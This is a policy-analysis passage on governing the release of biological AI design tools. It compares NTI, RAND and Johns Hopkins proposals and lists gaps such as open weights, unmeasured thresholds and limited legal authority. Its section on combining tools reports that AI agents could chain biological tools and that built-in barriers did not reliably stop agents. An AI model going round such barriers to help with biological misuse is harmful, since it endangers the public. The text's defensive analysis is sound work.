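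Outside review also takes more time. One reviewer spending a week on each of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's survey would need about 25 working years. Most of those models presumably need no review, but somebody has to pick out the ones that do, and a developer can often make that judgment about its own model in an afternoon.

Self-assessment costs more than it appears to when it is done well. Google DeepMind began considering AlphaFold's effects on biosecurity in 2020 and had specialist staff, while a university group of five people may not know any biosecurity experts. Carter and Butchello found that even well-resourced developers had made ad hoc assessments that were highly specific to their own tools. They ask funders to pay for public scoring guides vetted by biosecurity experts. These guides would help developers assess tools on a common scale, but they would not reduce a developer's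 interest in a favorable answer.

Full release makes that interest more serious, because the most lenient developer can decide for everyone. Suppose five groups separately build similar hazardous models, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging its own model safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one group publishes is 67%. If only one does, the other four take on the burden of restricting access while a misuser can download the fifth model. An outside judge who sees all five models would also make mistakes, but could at least treat the models alike.

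Under the procedure for the data levels, someone else reviews the scientist's own classification, which is a reasonable compromise. A funder could try a small version for tools without waiting for Congress, by requiring one outside reviewer to agree before a grantee posts any model weights. The reviewer would need to see the model's training data and test results, and the funder would have to pay for the reviewer's time. The requirement would not cover companies, but most of the publicly documented models come from universities.

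### Whether two assessors would agree

Ratings from any of these judges would be more credible if two judges, working separately, gave the same tool the same level. Carter and Butchello don't report testing this for NTI's levels, and RAND mentions no such test in its description of the Observatory, which builds on the index's approach.

Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Webster and colleagues published a detailed rubric for rating misuse-relevant capabilities, which Carter and Butchello call a helpful starting point. Two teams could independently apply it to the same tools. The developers could also rate their own tools, which would show whether they are more lenient than outsiders.

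The raw rate of agreement would overstate how consistent the assessors were. Two assessors who assigned the index's three colors at random, in the same proportions as the real ratings, would still agree about 38% of the time. If real assessors agreed on 60% of the tools, they would be only about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Under NTI's framework, disagreements between levels 1 and 2 would matter most, because a level 1 tool is released to everyone and the release cannot be undone.

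Two assessors can also agree and both be wrong, particularly if they read the same papers. The forum post *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* says that basic measurements of what biological models can do are still missing. Without those measurements, comparing assessors' ratings could show that a scale is unreliable, but not that a reliable scale is correct.

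## Gaps that none of the three proposals closes

Ratings would do little about tools that anyone can already download, even if two assessors agreed on every tool. This is the first of six gaps that the NTI, RAND and Johns Hopkins proposals leave open.

### Tools already released

An access tier controls who can get a tool from now on. Once a tool has been released, nobody can recall it or effectively restrict it, as Zakaria noted in her January talk. RAND Europe's assessors came closest to addressing this because they rated published tools, and eight of the 13 they rated Red were fully open source. They recommended testing the Red tools in depth, but a bad result would not take the weights away from anyone who already had them.

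The size of this gap depends partly on how quickly tools go out of date. More than half of the 57 tools in the index had appeared in the previous 18 months. If the field kept up that pace and developers restricted every hazardous new tool, most hazardous tools at the frontier would have access checks within about 18 months. But older tools would still work, and if one is already good enough for some harmful purpose, restricting its successors only keeps the hazard from growing.

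The main remedy is to have the companies that make DNA screen orders, because they can do so whichever tool produced the sequence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) reports on a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts, who thought measures outside the AI model were currently the most practical. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* recommends compulsory screening of every order longer than 50 letters of genetic sequence, including orders from private companies.

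US screening rules apply mostly to federally funded research, so a universal rule would probably need an act of Congress, and it would not cover suppliers abroad. Screening software can also miss sequences that AI has altered. The Frontier Model Forum reports that upgraded software caught some of these sequences in recent tests, and that developers will have to keep adapting it.

NTI has developed a standard for records that would show DNA companies what an AI-designed sequence is meant to do. The standard will help more with new tools than with old ones, because a program released before it existed won't produce the record unless someone updates it, and someone intending misuse has no reason to do that.

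### Lines that nobody has measured

To place a tool at level 3 instead of level 2 with confidence, a developer would need a test and a score that separates the levels. Someone would also have to show that tools above that score help misusers more than tools below it. None of the three organizations has done this.

The Johns Hopkins researchers have gone furthest, because they want officials to set thresholds in advance and tie each one to a precaution. But the figures they proposed in 2024, and later dropped, measured only the size of a training run, and Halstead considers it an open question how well computing power predicts a biological AI tool's capability. Carter and Butchello concede that the field has no established way to assign levels, and the index applies its cut-offs to expert opinions about published papers.

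Participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting said measurement is hard in biology because a model's output can look convincing and still fail in the laboratory, where results depend on uneven data, local conditions and skills that people learn only by doing the work. They warned against overconfidence both in the models and in today's obstacles, which may not last.

Evidence also reaches policymakers late. One participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 was published in 2024 and used models built in 2022. A similar three-year delay would be worse for biological AI tools, because half of the frontier tools can be replaced within 18 months.

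The Federation suggests a government team that could quickly measure how much AI helps people with biological tasks and track the trend. The team would publish its general findings and share sensitive details privately. Policymakers would get more current evidence, though mostly about chatbots. The Johns Hopkins Center doubts that such trials suit biological AI tools.

Even with good measurements, officials would still have to decide how much help is too much. Suppose a trial showed that a tool raised trained biologists' success at some task from 10% to 15%. One official could call that a gain of five percentage points and another a 50% increase, and they could not determine from the trial alone whether the tool belonged above or below a threshold.

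### Hazards that change after release

A developer may assess a tool carefully and find a year later that it is more hazardous than it seemed, perhaps because others have trained it further. The developer's options then depend on how it released the tool.

If a tool runs behind an API, the host can tighten the checks within a day. If the developer released the weights at NTI's level 2 or above, users had to identify themselves, so the developer can contact them. However, Carter and Butchello do not suggest a licence term that would oblige those users to delete the tool or pass stricter checks. At level 1, the developer may not know who has a copy. A registration form therefore lets the developer contact users as well as check their affiliations, which slightly strengthens the case for requiring one when a tool's level is in doubt.

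The Johns Hopkins guideline on weights comes closest to addressing modification, because it covers tools that someone could readily modify to show a capability of concern. But nobody has defined "readily", and which modifications count as easy may change. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose AI systems may help people restore abilities that a tool's developers deliberately filtered out. A modification that takes a specialist months today might take a less experienced person a week in 2028, with no change to the tool.

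The Forum wants AI companies to test whether their systems can rebuild or adapt biological AI tools in this way. The companies could then add safeguards to their own products. The university group that made the biological AI tool would benefit only if the companies shared their results, some of which would be too sensitive to publish.

The other remedy is RAND's planned Observatory, which its staff would update continuously. RAND mostly describes it as tracking new tools, and it is unclear how often the experts would reassess a tool or whether they would notice that somebody had adapted one. The staff would have no power to make a developer respond.

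Zakaria recommends periodic reassessment, and Carter and Butchello want their guidance revisited over time, but none of them sets a date for reassessing a particular tool. Pannu's six-month reviews would apply to the government's definitions, not to individual tools. A tool's hazard relative to its alternatives can also fall. A model that once had unique data may add nothing after others publish similar data, but its users would still face the old checks until the developer thought to relax them.

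### Tools in combination

The three organizations grade one tool, one dataset or one use at a time. The seven-step chain that Qureshi and colleagues describe shows how this can mislead. Suppose, using the same invented numbers as before, that each step has a 50% chance of success and that four tools each raise a different step to 75%. Each tool by itself makes the whole attack one and a half times as likely to succeed, which an assessor might reasonably call a small effect. Someone who could use all four would be about five times as likely to succeed.

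Until recently few people could have used all four tools, because each takes expertise. The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 is about what happens when an AI agent supplies that expertise. The Forum defines an agent as a general-purpose model that can plan, remember, use other software and carry out long tasks on its own. A scientist working without one has to choose the right tool, prepare its inputs, interpret its outputs and get several programs to work together. An agent might do any of this for a beginner, which would make existing abilities easier to reach without any advance in biology.

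The Forum is also concerned that experts might use agents to link tools and attempt work that was previously impractical. It adds that harmful activity may be harder to notice or interrupt as agents do more of the work alone.

The evidence for these concerns is uneven. The Forum supports the concern about beginners with a June 2026 RAND assessment, which found that agents could already handle initial tasks in choosing and operating biological AI tools. Choosing and running a program is still far from producing anything in a laboratory. The Forum offers less evidence about experts, and it expects agents to coordinate longer workflows only "in the near future". It calls its findings preliminary and reports no experiments of its own.

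Johns Hopkins comes closest to closing this gap, because its researchers want evaluators to consider tools in combination. They have not explained how to choose which pairs to evaluate, and the 1,131 tools that RAND Europe found would make almost 640,000 pairs. In NTI's framework, the user checks that might keep automated programs away from a hosted tool begin only at level 3, and Carter and Butchello expect most tools to be below that. An agent could therefore query several of these tools in turn unless their hosts chose to stop it.

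Carter and Butchello include workflows that combine tools among the things that could be misused, but they give no rule for grading a workflow. The simplest rule would give it the level of its most hazardous part. In the example above, the four tools together would then get the same low level as each of them alone.

One possible remedy is to build barriers into the biological AI tools themselves. In the RAND study *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that such barriers did not reliably stop today's AI agents.

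The Frontier Model Forum concludes that safeguards have to work together across the AI model, the software that runs it as an agent, the biological AI tools and the services that host them. For riskier work, it suggests extra authorization, logs and human review. It also wants AI companies to monitor an agent's whole series of actions, since a single request may reveal little. This is the most promising idea in the brief, because the host of one biological AI tool sees only the requests sent to that tool, whereas the company running the agent can see every tool the agent uses.

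That advantage disappears when someone runs an openly released general-purpose model on their own computer, because no company monitors its use. The Forum acknowledges that open models raise the risk and that its members cannot monitor biological AI tools in general. Its suggestions are also voluntary. The Forum's members sell the agents, and the brief does not specify when a member should refuse to connect an agent to a biological AI tool.

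### Authority over developers

Developers can ignore any of these levels, colors or thresholds, because current law hardly regulates the release of biological design tools. The Belfer Center lists powers that the US government lacks even over the leading general-purpose models, including requiring a review before release, ordering outside audits and stopping a deployment. The two Johns Hopkins proposals come closest to closing this gap because they would create some of these powers for biological AI tools and their training data, but a legislature or agency would have to act on them first.

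An American law would also not apply to many developers, since the tools in RAND Europe's search came from 76 countries. Governments have some leverage over the largest language models because they can restrict exports of the scarce computer chips needed to train them. Zakaria pointed out that many biological AI tools need only modest computing power and open data, so export controls often don't affect them.

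The Belfer Center proposes that the US government set safety goals and license private auditors to enforce them, then extend the system through treaties. Private auditors could hire technical experts faster than a government agency can. But the proposal is for frontier models made by large companies. A university group that gives its tool away has no income to pay an auditor, and a treaty would take years even among friendly governments.

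*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025), an older NTI report, describes an exercise that NTI ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, industry and research worked through a fictional pandemic that killed 60 million people after an extremist group used AI tools to engineer a virus. The report concludes that existing security arrangements are not equipped for such a threat. It calls for an official international forum on AI and biology, and for national AI safety institutes that would help protect these capabilities.

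The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, because its designers wrote the attack into the scenario. The fictional attackers were well funded and included trained virologists, the kind of group that access checks are least likely to stop. The forum would give governments a place to coordinate and agree on good practice, but it could not order a developer to withhold a tool.

Operators of model-sharing websites may have more reach than diplomats in the short term. Carter and Butchello mention Hugging Face, where developers share AI models of all kinds and can require users to register and accept a licence. Such a site serves developers in many countries, so a rule it adopted would apply across borders without a treaty. Nobody can make the site adopt one, though, and a developer who objected could post the weights elsewhere.

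### Open-science rules and academic budgets

A scientist who follows NTI's advice may find it harder to publish. The US national laboratory that restricted its epidemic model told Carter and Butchello that this made the results much harder to publish, as very few journals would accept a paper without open access to the model.

Most journals and many funders have good reasons for requiring authors to share code and data. Even RAND's Steph Guerra, who wants access tiers for some data, told Axios it was "a good thing" that biology has been about discovery and saving lives rather than warfare.

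Journals' openness rules conflict with the upper levels of NTI's framework, because a journal with a strict policy expects any reader to be able to get the code and data.

NTI has thought about this problem more than RAND or Johns Hopkins has. Carter and Butchello want developers to accept peer review and replication as legitimate reasons for fuller access whenever possible. This would satisfy reviewers but not a rule that requires access for every reader. They also want publishers to help work out good practice, but they address their formal recommendations only to funders, developers and platforms.

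One of their participants suggested that journals create or support platforms for the tools they publish. It would be cheaper for a journal to allow exceptions to its openness rule, as *Science* did for the Microsoft study. But if journals made exceptions for hazardous tools, a company could protect its commercial secrets by exaggerating its model's risk level, publishing the paper and keeping the model private. Critics of the AlphaFold 3 paper already had trouble telling biosecurity reasons from commercial ones. Editors would need someone outside the company to confirm the risk level, which NTI's framework does not provide for.

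Money is the other obstacle, since few academic groups can pay to manage access. NTI again comes closest to a remedy by asking funders to provide cheap or free hosting.

Many interviewees thought developers would use a shared platform if it hosted their models and made them easier to use. Developers would benefit from joining because easier tools attract more users. Companies such as Tamarind Bio and Neurosnap already run biological AI tools through convenient interfaces. But they did not design their services to reduce biosecurity risks, and they have little commercial reason to host a specialized tool with 20 users.

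A convenient interface would also do little for scientists who want to examine a model's internals and change them, or for laboratories whose unpublished data cannot leave their own computers. Both groups need the weights, and they would still press developers for a full release even if hosting cost nothing.

Funders could ease both problems for their own grantees by paying for hosting and by accepting managed access as compliance with their openness rules when an outside reviewer agrees that a tool is at level 3 or 4. Hosting would be expensive and would have to continue after each grant ended. Changing the rules would require little more than the reviewers' time, so a funder could reasonably do that first.
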